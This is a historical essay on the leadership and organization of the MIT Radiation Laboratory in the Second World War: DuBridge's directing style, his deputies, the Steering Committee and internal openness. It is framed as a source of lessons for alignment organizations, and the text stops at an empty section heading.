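# How Lee DuBridge and a steering committee ran the MIT Radiation Laboratory, and which of their methods suit an alignment organization

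## The laboratory, its growth and the people who ran it

The Radiation Laboratory (Rad Lab) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was a civilian laboratory that developed microwave radar for the Allies in the Second World War. It opened in November 1940 with about 15 physicists, had 3,897 employees by August 1945, and closed on 31 December of that year. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, directed it from beginning to end, together with two senior colleagues and a weekly committee of division heads. They had to decide who worked on what, who could refuse, and how to settle arguments, while the laboratory doubled in size about every eight months. Alignment organizations, which mainly research how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend and within ethical limits, face a similar problem when they grow fast.

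### Why a new laboratory, and why at MIT

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo. An echo that returns after one microsecond comes from an object 164 yards away (Baxter, *Scientists Against Time*, 1968). The direction of the antenna gives the direction of the object, so a narrower beam locates the object more precisely. For an antenna of a given size, shorter waves make a narrower beam. The US Army and Navy already had working radar in 1940, but it used fairly long waves. Microwaves, with a wavelength of about ten centimeters or less, would allow an antenna small enough for a fighter plane, a beam that could distinguish two neighboring ships, and a better chance of detecting low-flying aircraft. But no American tube could then generate microwave pulses with enough power.

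In September 1940 a British mission under Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, brought the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves, to the United States and explained how it worked. German bombers were attacking British cities by night, so the British most wanted a microwave radar set for night fighters. They also urged the Americans to set up one large laboratory for the whole field, as Britain had done.

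The Americans decided to staff the laboratory mainly with physicists. DuBridge gave the reasons in the closing volume of its technical series, Henney's *Index* (1953): British physicists had already done well at this work, industry was taking the radio engineers, and hardly any engineers had training in microwaves. The military laboratories were working on longer wavelengths, so a separate civilian effort would not duplicate their work.

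Accounts differ on how deliberate the choice of MIT was. Baxter lists its advantages as the nearby sea, an airport, and nearly twenty staff who already worked on microwaves. Karl Compton, then president of MIT, described a more hurried choice in his essay for Henney's volume. The first plan was to use a Carnegie Institution laboratory in Washington, but it was too full. The second was to use an Army hangar at Bolling Field, but the Army withdrew it just before the meeting that was to approve the plan. Compton then telephoned MIT to ask for 11,000 square feet of floor space and a hangar in East Boston, and had his answer within hours. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later MIT institution that took on many Rad Lab veterans, Compton was reluctant to host the project because of what it might do to the campus. He later thought it lucky that the first two plans had failed, since neither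 Washington site could have held the laboratory at its eventual size.

The laboratory began with three projects: the night-fighter radar, a radar to aim antiaircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system later called Loran. On 4 January 1941, a crude microwave set was picking up echoes from the Boston skyline. By the end of the war, the laboratory had worked on some 100 models of radar, for uses including finding submarines, bombing through cloud and watching harbors. DuBridge admitted that the night-fighter set mattered less in the war than the projects that grew out of it.

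### Who answered to whom

Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution, was at the top of the hierarchy and reported directly to President Roosevelt. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved Bush's plan for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to pay civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later he created a wider agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush ran and which included NDRC.

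Compton's division of NDRC handled radar detection through a section under Alfred Loomis. This section, the Microwave Committee, founded and supervised the Rad Lab, and in December 1942 it became Division 14 of NDRC. Its early members came from two universities and from the firms with the most microwave experience, which were Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry. DuBridge answered to the committee and compared it to a board of trustees. But the committee and the laboratory's leadership overlapped, and by July 1945 DuBridge and his colleague I. I. Rabi were members of the committee themselves.

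MIT became the contractor because NDRC had no power to run laboratories and could only make contracts with institutions that ran them. MIT employed the staff, provided the buildings, bought the equipment and billed the government, but left technical direction to the scientists. DuBridge (1946), in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, called the result a "quasi-governmental agency". Compton described the arrangement more exactly, saying that the laboratory was responsible to MIT for money and to NDRC for its general direction, and was to be as autonomous as possible within those limits. Compton was both president of MIT and a member of NDRC, which awarded the contract, and he stayed out of the formal decision.

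MIT took a financial risk as the contractor. Research began in November 1940, but the parties did not sign the contract until February 1941. Government accountants cleared vouchers so slowly that MIT was at times out of pocket by several million dollars. In the spring of 1941 the universities that had lent their physicists for a year wanted to know whether to expect them back, and Congress would not vote the next year's money until the end of June. MIT's executive committee guaranteed half a million dollars in salaries, about half of what was needed, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. guaranteed the other half million. Compton believed that the staff would have broken up after its first year without these guarantees.

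### The four men

Two of the four principal figures were named Loomis, but they were not related. Alfred Loomis, the outsider of the four, was a New York lawyer and banker who had built a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park and paid for his own research there. By 1940 he had moved on to microwaves, which made him an obvious choice to head the Microwave Committee. He also contributed technical ideas, including Loran. He supervised the Rad Lab but held no post in it.

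DuBridge (1901–1994) came from a poor and unsettled family in the Midwest. According to *Lee Alvin DuBridge*, Greenstein's 1997 memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, he studied how light knocks electrons out of metals, then became chair of physics at Rochester at 33 and built a cyclotron there, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. He became dean of the faculty in 1938. Alfred Loomis and Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, picked him as director of the laboratory. He knew nothing about microwaves when he arrived, never claimed to have mastered the circuitry, and described his own part in the work as largely administrative. After the war he was president of the California Institute of Technology for 23 years.

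F. Wheeler Loomis, also a physicist, joined in January 1941 as associate director and handled personnel and administration. I. I. Rabi came from Columbia University within weeks of the opening. He led the research division, also became an associate director, and won the 1944 Nobel Prize in Physics while at the laboratory. DuBridge recalled in Aaserud's *Interview of Lee DuBridge* (1986) that Rabi was especially good at persuading officers that they needed a radar for which no military requirement existed.

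Most of the first recruits already knew one another. Lawrence, who did much of the early hiring, turned to people who had built cyclotrons, because cyclotrons, like radar, depend on large amounts of high-frequency power. DuBridge told Aaserud that he had hired his good friends in physics, who then brought in theirs. Any judgment of how well the laboratory ran should allow for this, since a director's job is easier when he starts with friends rather than strangers.

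### How fast it grew

DuBridge told the same interviewer that he had expected to need 30 or 40 people. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the laboratory grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people. DuBridge's essay in Henney's volume gives staff numbers for the opening day and the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the encyclopedia article *Lee A. DuBridge* gives them for the winters of 1940 and 1942.

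| Date | People |
|---|---|
| 10 November 1940 | about 15 physicists |
| Mid-December 1940 | about 30 physicists, plus six support workers |
| 7 December 1941 | over 400 employees |
| Early 1942 | about 500 employees |
| August 1945 | 3,897 employees |

The laboratory grew from 30 physicists in December 1940 to 3,897 employees in August 1945. That is almost exactly seven doublings in 56 months, or one every eight months. The first number leaves out the three guards, two stockroom men and one secretary who also worked there then, but including them lengthens the doubling time only to a little over eight months.

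The laboratory doubled in size about every three and a half months in its first year, and about every thirteen months from Pearl Harbor to the end. But it added more people after Pearl Harbor, a net gain of about 80 a month compared with some 30 a month before. The first year was a strain because nearly everyone was new. Later the trouble was the laboratory's size, and in 1942 the leaders argued over how far to let it expand.

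Many accounts say the Rad Lab had 4,000 scientists, and Greenstein writes of 4,000 scientists and engineers. But in August 1945 it had only 1,189 scientists and engineers, three in ten of its employees. The other 2,708 (1,301 men and 1,407 women) were technicians, mechanics, draftsmen, clerks and people who assembled circuits. The mistake probably comes from the word "staff". Inside the laboratory it meant only scientists and engineers, but DuBridge himself wrote in 1953 of a staff of just under 4,000. The smaller number is more useful for studying how a few leaders steered the research.

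These scientists were also young. Baxter reports that on 8 March 1944 the laboratory employed 925 men with staff ratings, of whom 290 were 25 or younger. Compton explained to the War Department that hardly any older people knew the subject.

### What it cost

Published figures for the laboratory's budget appear to conflict. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives an annual budget of $13 million. Greenstein says it reached $50 million a year, and *Education*, Time's 1955 profile of DuBridge, also gives a final budget of $50 million.

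The wartime total resolves most of the conflict between these figures. OSRD gave MIT research contracts worth $106.8 million, and 94 percent of MIT's government contract work was radar research at the Rad Lab, so the laboratory's share was about $100 million. That averages a little over $19 million a year over its 62 months. Spending $50 million a year for that long would have come to about $250 million, so the $50 million figure can only be the rate at the very end. This is consistent with MIT Lincoln Laboratory's figure of close to $4 million a month at the peak in 1945. The $13 million figure is too low for an average. It might fit one of the early years, but the museum doesn't name a year, so the figure is best left out.

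NDRC had approved a first contract of $455,000 by 25 October 1940, before the physicists had assembled in Cambridge. Time also reports that someone at an early budget conference proposed $25,000, and that Lawrence felt hopelessly daring when he suggested twice as much. This may have happened, but both sums are far smaller than the first contract.

### The witnesses

Nearly everything known about how the Rad Lab ran comes from people who belonged to it or admired it. The fullest account is *Radar in World War II* by Henry Guerlac, a trained historian whom the laboratory hired to write its history while work was still under way. He had better access than any later writer could get, but he was also writing about his employer. His book stayed unpublished until 1987. *Detecting Radar's Development*, a review in The Scientist, attributes the delay to inventors who feared for their patents, while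 DuBridge recalled that publishers thought the public had read enough about the war. Baxter wrote the official history of OSRD as a whole, with a foreword by Bush, who had run it. The main account by an outsider, Robert Buderi's *The Invention That Changed the World* (1996), came half a century after the events.

The memoirs and interviews come mostly from people who had helped win a war, made lifelong friends and gone on to distinguished careers, and they were unlikely to dwell on bad meetings. They were also recalling events from decades earlier in the interviews. DuBridge was 84 when he spoke to Aaserud, and other veterans recorded theirs in the early 1990s, including the physicist H. Guyford Stever in ETHW's *Oral-History*. Accounts from people who left early or disliked the place are harder to find, as are accounts from the 2,708 employees who were not scientists.

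Later accounts also repeat earlier praise. In the 1955 profile, H. Rowan Gaither, a foundation president, says DuBridge "exerted not authority, but leadership." Forty-two years later Greenstein, who mentions DuBridge's appearance on Time's cover in 1955, describes his style in almost the same words, so the two accounts may well reflect a single opinion.

The accounts are still useful. Dates, headcounts and contract sums are fairly reliable, because several people recorded them for practical reasons. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve some trust, such as DuBridge's admission that long-range research always had to struggle against the pressure to finish equipment. General statements about harmony and good leadership are less reliable, and they are worth most where a particular decision supports them. The laboratory's own papers survive among the OSRD records listed in the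 National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, so historians can still check the recollections against what people wrote at the time.

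## The director and his two deputies

DuBridge had the last word inside the laboratory but seldom used it. He left most decisions to the people who would do the work, but he could settle a question himself when his colleagues disagreed or when the whole laboratory had to commit itself. Greenstein, a professor of astronomy at Caltech while DuBridge was its president, writes that DuBridge listened well but "could be finally decisive".

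### Why he gave few orders

The staff would have been hard to command. Joseph Platt, a former student of DuBridge's who joined the laboratory during the war, estimated that at least 400 of its people, including some of the best, were not used to taking orders from anyone. If they were all scientists and engineers, they made up about a third of the laboratory's 1,189. Platt gave this estimate at DuBridge's memorial service, and Caltech's magazine printed the tributes in 1994 as *Lee A. DuBridge*. The tributes are fond and may be exaggerated, but the estimate is plausible because many of these people came from universities, where they had largely chosen their own research. Some were only on leave and could go back, though younger men were less free to leave because they risked conscription.

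DuBridge was also badly placed to give technical orders because he had not mastered the circuitry. A head with that problem can end up making rules instead. *Ragnar Rollefson* (Nebeker, 1991) is an interview with a Wisconsin physicist who joined the Rad Lab in 1942 and toured the Army's laboratories in the 1950s as its chief scientist. At one of them, Rollefson found the staff furious. The officer in charge had ruled that anyone who came in late must write a letter of explanation to a senior official and get a supervisor to write another. That morning, many people were late because workmen were resurfacing the parking area. Rollefson thought that the scientists already knew what to do, so an officer without technical training could only administer. DuBridge had a similar gap in his knowledge, but he had plenty of other work and left the technical questions to people who understood them.

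### When he did decide

*The Purists*, Time's 1955 profile, gives one example of DuBridge backing a project against opposition. The physicist Luis Alvarez had invented ground-controlled approach, in which ground controllers track an aircraft by radar and tell the pilot how to land. At first Alvarez had little support except DuBridge's faith in the idea. The objections from Washington stopped after the equipment brought in a group of lost aircraft one night in Britain. The profile doesn't specify who had objected, or whether DuBridge gave Alvarez people, money or only encouragement. But a chairman without authority of his own could not have let the laboratory work on a device that its customers did not yet want.

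DuBridge also drew up the plan for the reorganization of March 1942, after his colleagues had proposed rival ones.

The leaders' decisions could look different to the staff below them. Rollefson worked in a group that developed advanced equipment under Jim Lawson, an expert on receivers. Around the end of 1942, Lawson came back from the division heads' weekly Steering Committee meeting and announced that the group was now working on protection against jamming. Rollefson told Nebeker that sudden changes of program imposed from above did more than anything else to ruin morale in military laboratories, and gave Lawson's announcement as an example. He then took much of this back, explaining that the laboratory had only said it needed help and that nobody had told the group to stop its other projects. Lawson saw several ways to make receivers less sensitive to jamming, so the group kept working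 on receivers, and Rollefson also continued his work on high-power radar.

The two halves of this account are compatible, because the committee chose the problem, while the group chose how to tackle it and how much of its earlier work to keep. Rollefson's discomfort is the nearest thing to a complaint about the laboratory's leadership in these recollections, and it concerned a committee decision, not DuBridge himself.

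### Who ran the laboratory while he was away

According to Greenstein, DuBridge went to Washington almost every week and flew to Europe in 1943, 1944 and 1945. DuBridge told Aaserud that his business in Washington included serving on the radar committee of the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint American and British command, and frequently visiting, with his colleagues, the general who was their main contact in the air force. The committee discussed what radar the services needed and how they should use it. On his last European trip, according to Buderi, DuBridge planned how to close the laboratory's branches in England and Paris.

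Seitz (1991), in *Francis Wheeler Loomis*, writes that one of the main tasks of DuBridge and Wheeler Loomis was to protect the laboratory's freedom of action from meddling by Washington. Without that freedom, DuBridge could not have let his scientists decide things for themselves.

In Cambridge, DuBridge worked mostly with people. He told Aaserud that the laboratory's growth mainly made it harder to keep track of everything. One remedy was a meeting every week or two where the thirty or more group leaders told one another what they were doing. DuBridge also found time for the Navy officers who came to learn how to run and repair radar sets. One of them, Ruben Mettler, who later chaired Caltech's trustees, remembered that DuBridge talked to his group several times and gave straight answers to sensitive questions. DuBridge and his wife Doris were also at the center of the laboratory's social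 life, which included picnics, inside jokes and comic songs.

In a speech to the assembled staff in August 1945, according to Buderi, DuBridge singled out Wheeler Loomis for running the laboratory's day-to-day operations. The remark is better evidence than most of what the veterans said later. Speeches of thanks tend to be generous, but the staff knew who had been dealing with their requests for nearly five years.

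### What Wheeler Loomis and Rabi did

Wheeler Loomis was 51 when he arrived, twelve years older than the director. He had run the physics department at the University of Illinois since 1929 and built it up during the Depression by hiring young physicists before they were well known. Slichter (1980), in *Francis Wheeler Loomis*, names Norman Ramsey and Lee Haworth among these recruits, and both later worked at the Rad Lab. Loomis had also served in the Army, testing antiaircraft guns as a captain in the First World War, whereas DuBridge had had almost no dealings with government before 1940.

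Slichter describes Loomis as a keen judge of scientific talent, which suited his job of handling personnel, and as direct, with a dry sense of humor. Loomis once listed his hobbies as yachting, in a "15 foot nondescript", and "mountaineering, or at least hilling." He remained interested in the staff until the laboratory closed. At the end of the war, he assigned the physicist Gerald Tape to a placement office, where Tape's job was to help people return to their studies or find university posts (interview in Nebeker 1991, *Gerald F. Tape*).

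Buderi calls Rabi a "scientific oracle", whom anyone on the staff could consult about a technical problem. A young physicist could get an opinion from one of the best in the country without also having to ask for approval. DuBridge could back a person or a project on general grounds and leave the physics questions that were beyond him to Rabi.

It is unclear how often people went to Rabi, and there were other people they could go to. For example, when Rollefson wanted to run a radar set far beyond its rated power, he went to the magnetron group. A man there kept raising the power while Rollefson kept changing the antenna so that it would not spark. Rabi was perhaps harder to replace in arguments with officers, where he pounded the table a good deal.

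### The saying about yes and no

The best-known description of how the two administrators worked together is a joke: "DuBridge said 'Yes.' Loomis said 'No.'" Buderi's 1996 book attributes it to a member of the laboratory. Greenstein does not use it in his account of the laboratory, and neither do Seitz and Slichter in their memorials of Loomis. Seitz, Slichter, Rollefson and Tape also describe no request that Loomis turned down at the Rad Lab. The joke is decent evidence of how the two men struck somebody who worked for them, but not of how often either of them refused anything.

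Other accounts don't divide the roles this way. Time credits DuBridge with "an easy mixture of tact and firmness", and Seitz credits both men with perfect tact. DuBridge could refuse people at least by the time he was at Caltech, where Greenstein recalls that he "somehow knew how to say 'no'" and still keep a professor's friendship.

The pattern behind the joke may have come from the two men's duties and schedules. Guerlac wrote that the only limit on the laboratory was the supply of scientists, and Greenstein describes its budget as unlimited. That is an exaggeration, but people were clearly harder to get than money. Loomis was in charge of people, so he would have had to refuse many requests whatever his temperament. DuBridge spent more time on new uses for radar and could encourage many of them. He was also away so often that anyone with an urgent request was likely to find Loomis in the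 office. None of the accounts suggests that the two men agreed to play these parts.

Some of the most painful refusals came from outside the laboratory. Tape told Nebeker that he had led a small project to send the radar picture from an aircraft down to a ship, so that the commander could see it instead of relying on a voice report from a junior operator. With an aircraft and a radar set, Tape and two technical colleagues flew along the New England coast, received the picture at a station on a hill near Boston, and made a twenty-minute film for the Navy. The proposal went almost to the top before the Navy turned it down, because its ships had no room for the receiving equipment. The project ended after about a year, and Tape moved to another group. In 1944, when Japanese suicide pilots were attacking the fleet, the Navy came back and asked for such a system.

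Tape was disappointed but did not hold it against the laboratory. The armed services had made the decision, so neither DuBridge nor Loomis had to tell him his project was over. A laboratory without an outside customer would have to make more of these decisions itself, and its staff might remember its leaders less fondly.

### What their colleagues thought of them

Rabi gave Time the most generous verdict on DuBridge: "He made the people there become great men because he believed them great." This remark and Gaither's about leadership and authority both describe DuBridge's effect on people, but neither man gives an example in the profile.

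Loomis also had admirers. When Rollefson left the laboratory for the last time, he told Loomis that it was the best place he had ever worked and that he thought the management was largely responsible. Tape could have returned to Cornell after the war but went to Illinois, partly because he liked Loomis, who was going back to head the physics department there.

Most of these witnesses had reasons to be kind. DuBridge had hired both Platt and Seitz at Rochester. Loomis later hired Seitz and Slichter at Illinois and headed Tape's department there. Rabi had helped run the laboratory he was praising. People who found Loomis high-handed were unlikely to follow him to Illinois or to be asked to write his memorial.

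Rollefson is the most independent of them, since he went back to his old job at Wisconsin and owed his career to neither man. He is also the only one who offered a criticism, of the switch to anti-jamming, so his praise deserves more weight. But he told Nebeker that he had been lucky to land in advanced development, among very good people, doing the work he liked best. Someone with a duller assignment, or one of the women who spent the war assembling circuits, might have judged the management differently.

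### Whether the split protected trust

The argument for having the director approve requests and a deputy refuse them is that people will talk more freely to the director. They will bring him half-finished ideas and admit when something is going wrong. Refusals may also be better, because a deputy who sees all the requests can compare them, while a director who listens to one persuasive scientist at a time can easily promise the same engineer to three projects.

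The drawback is that someone who has been refused cannot tell whether the director agreed, or even knew. The director also gets credit for being encouraging while his deputy gets blamed for the shortages. The arrangement works only if the two mostly agree. If DuBridge had often overruled Loomis, everyone would have learned to go straight to DuBridge, but if he had never done so, appealing to him would have been pointless. The recollections contain no case of DuBridge either overruling Loomis or declining to.

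An episode at Caltech, which DuBridge described to Goodstein (1982) in *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)*, offers a partial test. The chemist Linus Pauling had a large suite of laboratories there, but he was spending much of his time on political campaigns and his students were drifting away. Ernest Swift, who chaired the chemistry division, needed the space for others. In some distress, he told DuBridge that it was his duty as chairman to ask Pauling for it, and he did. Pauling took the request as the ultimate insult and decided to leave because, in his view, Caltech did not appreciate him. DuBridge admitted that he was relieved.

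Here a subordinate delivered the unwelcome message, and DuBridge, the president, stayed in the background, though he had known about it beforehand. This did not help much, since by DuBridge's account Pauling blamed the whole institution. Pauling had earlier trusted DuBridge a good deal. He had refused on principle to tell official investigators whether he was a Communist, but then came to DuBridge's office and swore to him privately that he never had been. So DuBridge had the kind of trust that the split is supposed to protect, but it was not enough to keep Pauling once he felt slighted. This is weak evidence, because DuBridge was 79 when he told the story and Pauling gave other reasons for leaving, including Caltech's failure to honor his Nobel Peace Prize. A famous, tenured professor is also in a very different position from a young physicist in wartime.

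After the war, when a young physicist at Illinois had a good offer elsewhere, Loomis occasionally promised him a permanent post as soon as one opened. According to Seitz, Loomis always kept his word, and the department came to call such a promise "Loomis tenure". People could rely on him when he said yes, which probably made his refusals easier to accept.

Loomis had the job of refusing requests, and Rollefson and Tape liked and trusted him anyway. DuBridge later refused people himself without losing their friendship. Both facts count against the idea that DuBridge needed a deputy to be unpopular for him. A more convincing advantage of the arrangement is that Loomis could give a final answer in Cambridge, so requests did not have to wait until DuBridge was back from Washington.

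## The Steering Committee: members, meetings and powers

The Steering Committee met every week to review the laboratory's general tasks and decide which projects came first. DuBridge, his deputies and the division heads sat on it, so most of its members had to carry out what they had agreed. The committee left methods and designs to the groups, the working teams that made up each division.

There is little direct evidence about the meetings. DuBridge's essay "Organization of the Radiation Laboratory", in Henney, never mentions the committee. The National Archives hold minutes of a Coordinating Committee from 1941 to 1945, and papers of a Standards Committee and a Project Committee, but their guide lists nothing under the Steering Committee's name. "Coordinating Committee" may have been another name for the Steering Committee, or for the larger meeting of group leaders. Guerlac and Buderi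 both describe the Steering Committee's duties, and the recollections of people in the groups help show the limits of those duties.

### Who sat on it

When the first recruits met in November 1940, they split the work among seven sections, including ones for antennas, receivers and transmitter tubes, and an eighth to fit the parts together. According to Buderi, Rabi compared joining a section to picking sides for baseball. The laboratory had no divisions until March 1942, so the first committee members cannot have been division heads and were probably DuBridge, his deputies and the section leaders. A committee can't have mattered much at first, because the laboratory's physicists, about thirty in all, could meet in one room. DuBridge wrote that most of the laboratory's key leaders had arrived by 1 January 1941, so many later division heads probably took part in the early discussions.

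The committee grew with the laboratory, to about twenty people. By 1945 it included the heads of the laboratory's eleven divisions and representatives of MIT, NDRC and the Research Construction Company, which built small numbers of new radar sets. The three directors and the division heads would have filled thirteen places, since Rabi was both an associate director and head of the research division. That would have left about seven for the outside representatives and anyone else. Only a few of the members came from MIT.

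DuBridge, Wheeler Loomis and Rabi are the only certain members. Robert Bacher, a physicist from Cornell, is a likely one. He ran the group that developed indicators, the screens that displayed radar signals, and Tape believed Bacher had been promoted by about 1943. Jim Lawson attended at least one meeting around the end of 1942, when he was leading a group, so either he was a member or the committee let people who were not division heads attend. The MIT Museum's *Steering Committee on Radiation* is a framed photograph of the members in 1944, but the museum's description doesn't name them. It comes from the papers of Denis Robinson, the British liaison representative, who may have been a member or a regular guest, or may just have kept the photograph as a memento.

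Formal membership may not have meant much. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) quotes DuBridge as writing that the laboratory never kept to "a rigid organization chart" and built its organization around the people available. Hackaday gives no source, but the quotation fits Lawson's presence at the meeting.

MIT, the Research Construction Company and NDRC probably had seats because their representatives could tell the committee at once whether a plan had the space, workshop time and money it needed, although no member left an explanation. The Army and Navy were the main customers but had no seats. They kept liaison offices in the laboratory instead, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited on an average day. The committee consulted the services before it set priorities.

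### What it decided and what it left to the groups

The committee set the laboratory's priorities, and some of its members had already helped to set radar priorities for the whole country. Compton, DuBridge and Alfred Loomis were civilian members of a radar committee under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Rabi was its chief analyst. In his essay for Henney, Compton says this committee imagined an American army landing in North Africa, crossing to Italy and advancing towards Germany. At each stage the members asked whether radar would help and whether a suitable set already existed. If no such set existed, they asked what a new one should do and how urgent it was. Compton dates the exercise to early 1943, but it must have taken place before the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942. By his account, the American radar program grew out of these discussions. DuBridge and Rabi could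 therefore tell the Steering Committee which kinds of radar mattered most, and why.

It is less clear who chose the division heads. DuBridge drew up the plan that created the divisions, so he may have named the first heads himself. If the committee helped choose later heads, its members were choosing their own colleagues.

Technical decisions belonged to the groups. In *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal* (Goldstein, 1991), O'Neal, whom Wheeler Loomis recruited from Illinois at about 26, describes building equipment to test radar sets. His group leader, the engineer Frank Gaffney, sent him to try his first test set on a Navy aircraft in freezing weather. After half an hour there, O'Neal decided it was too hard to use, and he designed another. Colleagues objected that the new version did not check the whole receiver, but O'Neal replied that it would still catch 95 to 99 percent of the problems,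 because they usually arose in the receiver's front end. The design went into production. O'Neal had to persuade his colleagues, and the Steering Committee plays no part in his account of the argument.

Gaffney could also refuse design changes. When O'Neal wanted to add one more position to a switch, Gaffney told him it was too late because the design had already gone to the manufacturer.

Groups also got many of their parts directly from one another, without needing a decision from the committee. Components groups developed one part of a radar, such as receivers, while systems groups built complete radars for particular uses. DuBridge told Aaserud that people building sets took their problems straight to the receiver or transmitter group and asked for something better. Sometimes the components groups brought them an improved part to try. O'Neal's group also had one or two men who were good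 at finding scarce resistors and condensers, in shops or in other groups.

Bush and Compton both thought this freedom was important. Bush wrote in his 1946 foreword to Baxter that OSRD's success depended on "extreme decentralization and great autonomy of individual units". Compton credited much of the laboratory's success to the staff's chance to take responsibility and initiative. Both had helped to create the system they were praising, but O'Neal's experience supports their view.

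### How one question moved through the laboratory

Relay radar, Tape's project to send an aircraft's radar picture down to a ship, shows how a project could start. In *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* (Nebeker, 1991), Tape recalls that several people in the laboratory had the idea. It reached him through Bacher, because displaying a radar picture at a distance was work for the indicator group. Tape's team adapted RCA equipment designed for television-guided bombs. Other projects could have used the team's aircraft and radar set, so someone above the team had probably agreed to the project. If the Steering Committee considered it, it most likely did so then, perhaps at Bacher's request, but Tape doesn't mention the committee.

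After the test flights, the decision about the project was no longer the laboratory's to make. The laboratory's military liaison officers helped staff find the right people in Washington, and Tape himself presented the project to the Navy, which refused it.

Lawson's announcement about jamming shows how a decision passed from the committee to the staff. Neither example follows a single question to the committee and back, but in both a senior man carried the message, and the younger physicists did not argue their own case before the committee.

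A large project needed more than one division head could arrange alone. Work on relay radar, for example, eventually involved nine of the eleven divisions after the Navy changed its mind about it in 1944. The Steering Committee brought all the division heads together every week, so they could arrange such work together.

### How it differed from other bodies

The Steering Committee set priorities that the divisions were supposed to follow, and its members could act on them quickly because they ran those divisions. This gave it more power than an advisory board, whose opinions a director is free to ignore. DuBridge could still settle a question himself, so the committee did not outrank him.

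It is not known whether the committee voted, and neither DuBridge nor Tape mentions a vote. Voting would have given the head of a small division as much weight as the head of either of the two big component divisions, and the division heads together could have outvoted DuBridge. It seems more likely that the members talked until most of them agreed and DuBridge decided if they could not, but only meeting minutes could confirm this.

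The Microwave Committee supervised the laboratory for the government and controlled its money. Compton lists sixteen members for July 1945, including Lawrence and M. J. Kelly of Bell Laboratories. The committee also paid for work elsewhere, and the Rad Lab received about 65 percent of OSRD's spending on radar. The Microwave Committee could compare the Rad Lab with other laboratories and companies and give work to any of them, while the Steering Committee could only divide the people and equipment the Rad Lab already had. A separate NDRC steering committee approved the laboratory's first contract but had no part in running the laboratory from week to week.

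The group leaders' meeting, held every week or two, was only for exchanging information. A leader could learn there that another group had already solved his problem, then ask that group directly for help. DuBridge told Aaserud that there were thirty or more leaders, but gave no date for that figure. Thirty groups in August 1945 would have averaged about forty scientists and engineers each, so there were probably more groups by then.

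Because this meeting was separate, the Steering Committee did not have to spend its time on news, and a group leader could admit a difficulty without the committee deciding his project's future on the spot. He still had reason to be careful, since his division head could easily hear about it.

### Openness inside the laboratory

The group leaders could talk freely because the laboratory deliberately shared technical information among its staff. DuBridge thought this contributed to the laboratory's success. Ideas from one group suggested new ones to another.

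Recruits went abruptly from knowing little about the laboratory's work to reading its technical reports. When O'Neal asked what the work at MIT was about, Wheeler Loomis could say only that it was not nuclear physics and might affect the outcome of the war. Tape learned what the laboratory did on his first day, when he also received a pile of technical reports. Though he was new and not an expert in electronics, he was soon helping to write four-page summaries, for generals and admirals, of every radar set in use, in production or under design. Tape told Nebeker that the summaries were probably the most highly classified collection of papers on radar at the time. The compilers made only a few copies, by hand.

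O'Neal's best example of this openness was a Tuesday evening seminar where the theoretical physicist Hans Bethe lectured on waveguides, the hollow metal tubes that carry microwaves through a radar set. Bethe said that if one waveguide lay on top of another with a hole between them, the energy leaking through the hole would travel in the opposite direction. O'Neal had been trying to make a directional coupler, a device that picks up power traveling one way along a waveguide. With one built into every radar, mechanics would no longer have to hold a small horn antenna in front of an aircraft to test its radar. He was too excited to sleep, went back to the laboratory around midnight, and had a working coupler by morning.

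At other evening meetings, officers described how they had used radar in the field and what they still needed. Anyone in the laboratory could come. Tape thought these talks helped the staff understand military needs and were good for morale.

Outsiders learned much less. O'Neal told Goldstein about a research chief at the metals company Allegheny Ludlum who had developed material for a radar component. The laboratory's staff told him exactly what properties the material should have but never what it was for. He learned its purpose roughly fifty years later, when he heard O'Neal give a talk on radar to sailors.

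Countermeasures, the work on detecting and jamming enemy radar and radio, was the exception inside the laboratory. Frederick Terman, an engineer from Stanford, set up a group for it in the Rad Lab's buildings. DuBridge recalled that everyone wanted to isolate this group because its work was especially secret. In July 1942 it moved to Harvard as the Radio Research Laboratory. The two laboratories kept in touch, but DuBridge had instructions not to let them become too close.

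This separation was awkward for people whose work involved both subjects. Radar operators had to practice recognizing and dealing with jamming, so Tape needed a second badge for the Harvard laboratory when he worked on training equipment. The rules were looser overseas, where field staff from the two laboratories stayed in the same hotel, ate together and discussed the problems they shared.

Security officials had feared leaks, but DuBridge told Aaserud that he knew of none to the Germans, Japanese or Russians. This doesn't prove that the openness was safe, because he could not have known about a spy whom nobody caught. Its benefits, however, were immediate.

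### What twenty people could know

In August 1945 a committee of twenty had one member for every 59 scientists and engineers, or for every 195 employees of all kinds. Each division averaged about 108 scientists and engineers. A division head could know his group leaders well and follow a few projects closely, but he depended on other people's reports for the rest of his division's work and knew even less about the other ten divisions.

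The committee's time was also short. The laboratory worked on about 100 models of radar during the war, though not all at once. If the committee had met for two hours a week and given each model ten minutes, it could have discussed only twelve a week and would have needed about two months to cover all 100.

The division heads were also competing for people, so each had a reason to make his own projects sound promising. The other members could check his claims by going to the seminars, asking people in the components groups, or talking to the officers who used the equipment. Rabi could give a technical opinion on a project outside his own division. In a closed laboratory, the committee would have depended much more on what each division head chose to report.

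Even with good information, the members could judge a project's importance to the war, or whether two projects needed the same engineers, better than they could judge the details of a circuit. People who repaired receivers were the right ones to judge O'Neal's claim that his test set could skip part of the receiver and still find nearly every fault. The committee left such questions to the groups out of necessity as well as trust.

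## How people and projects were allocated

The Rad Lab's leaders chose much of its work by guessing what the Army and Navy would soon need, and then had to persuade the services to want it. When they created the divisions in 1942, they picked the strongest scientists first and then designed posts to suit them.

### Guessing what the services would need

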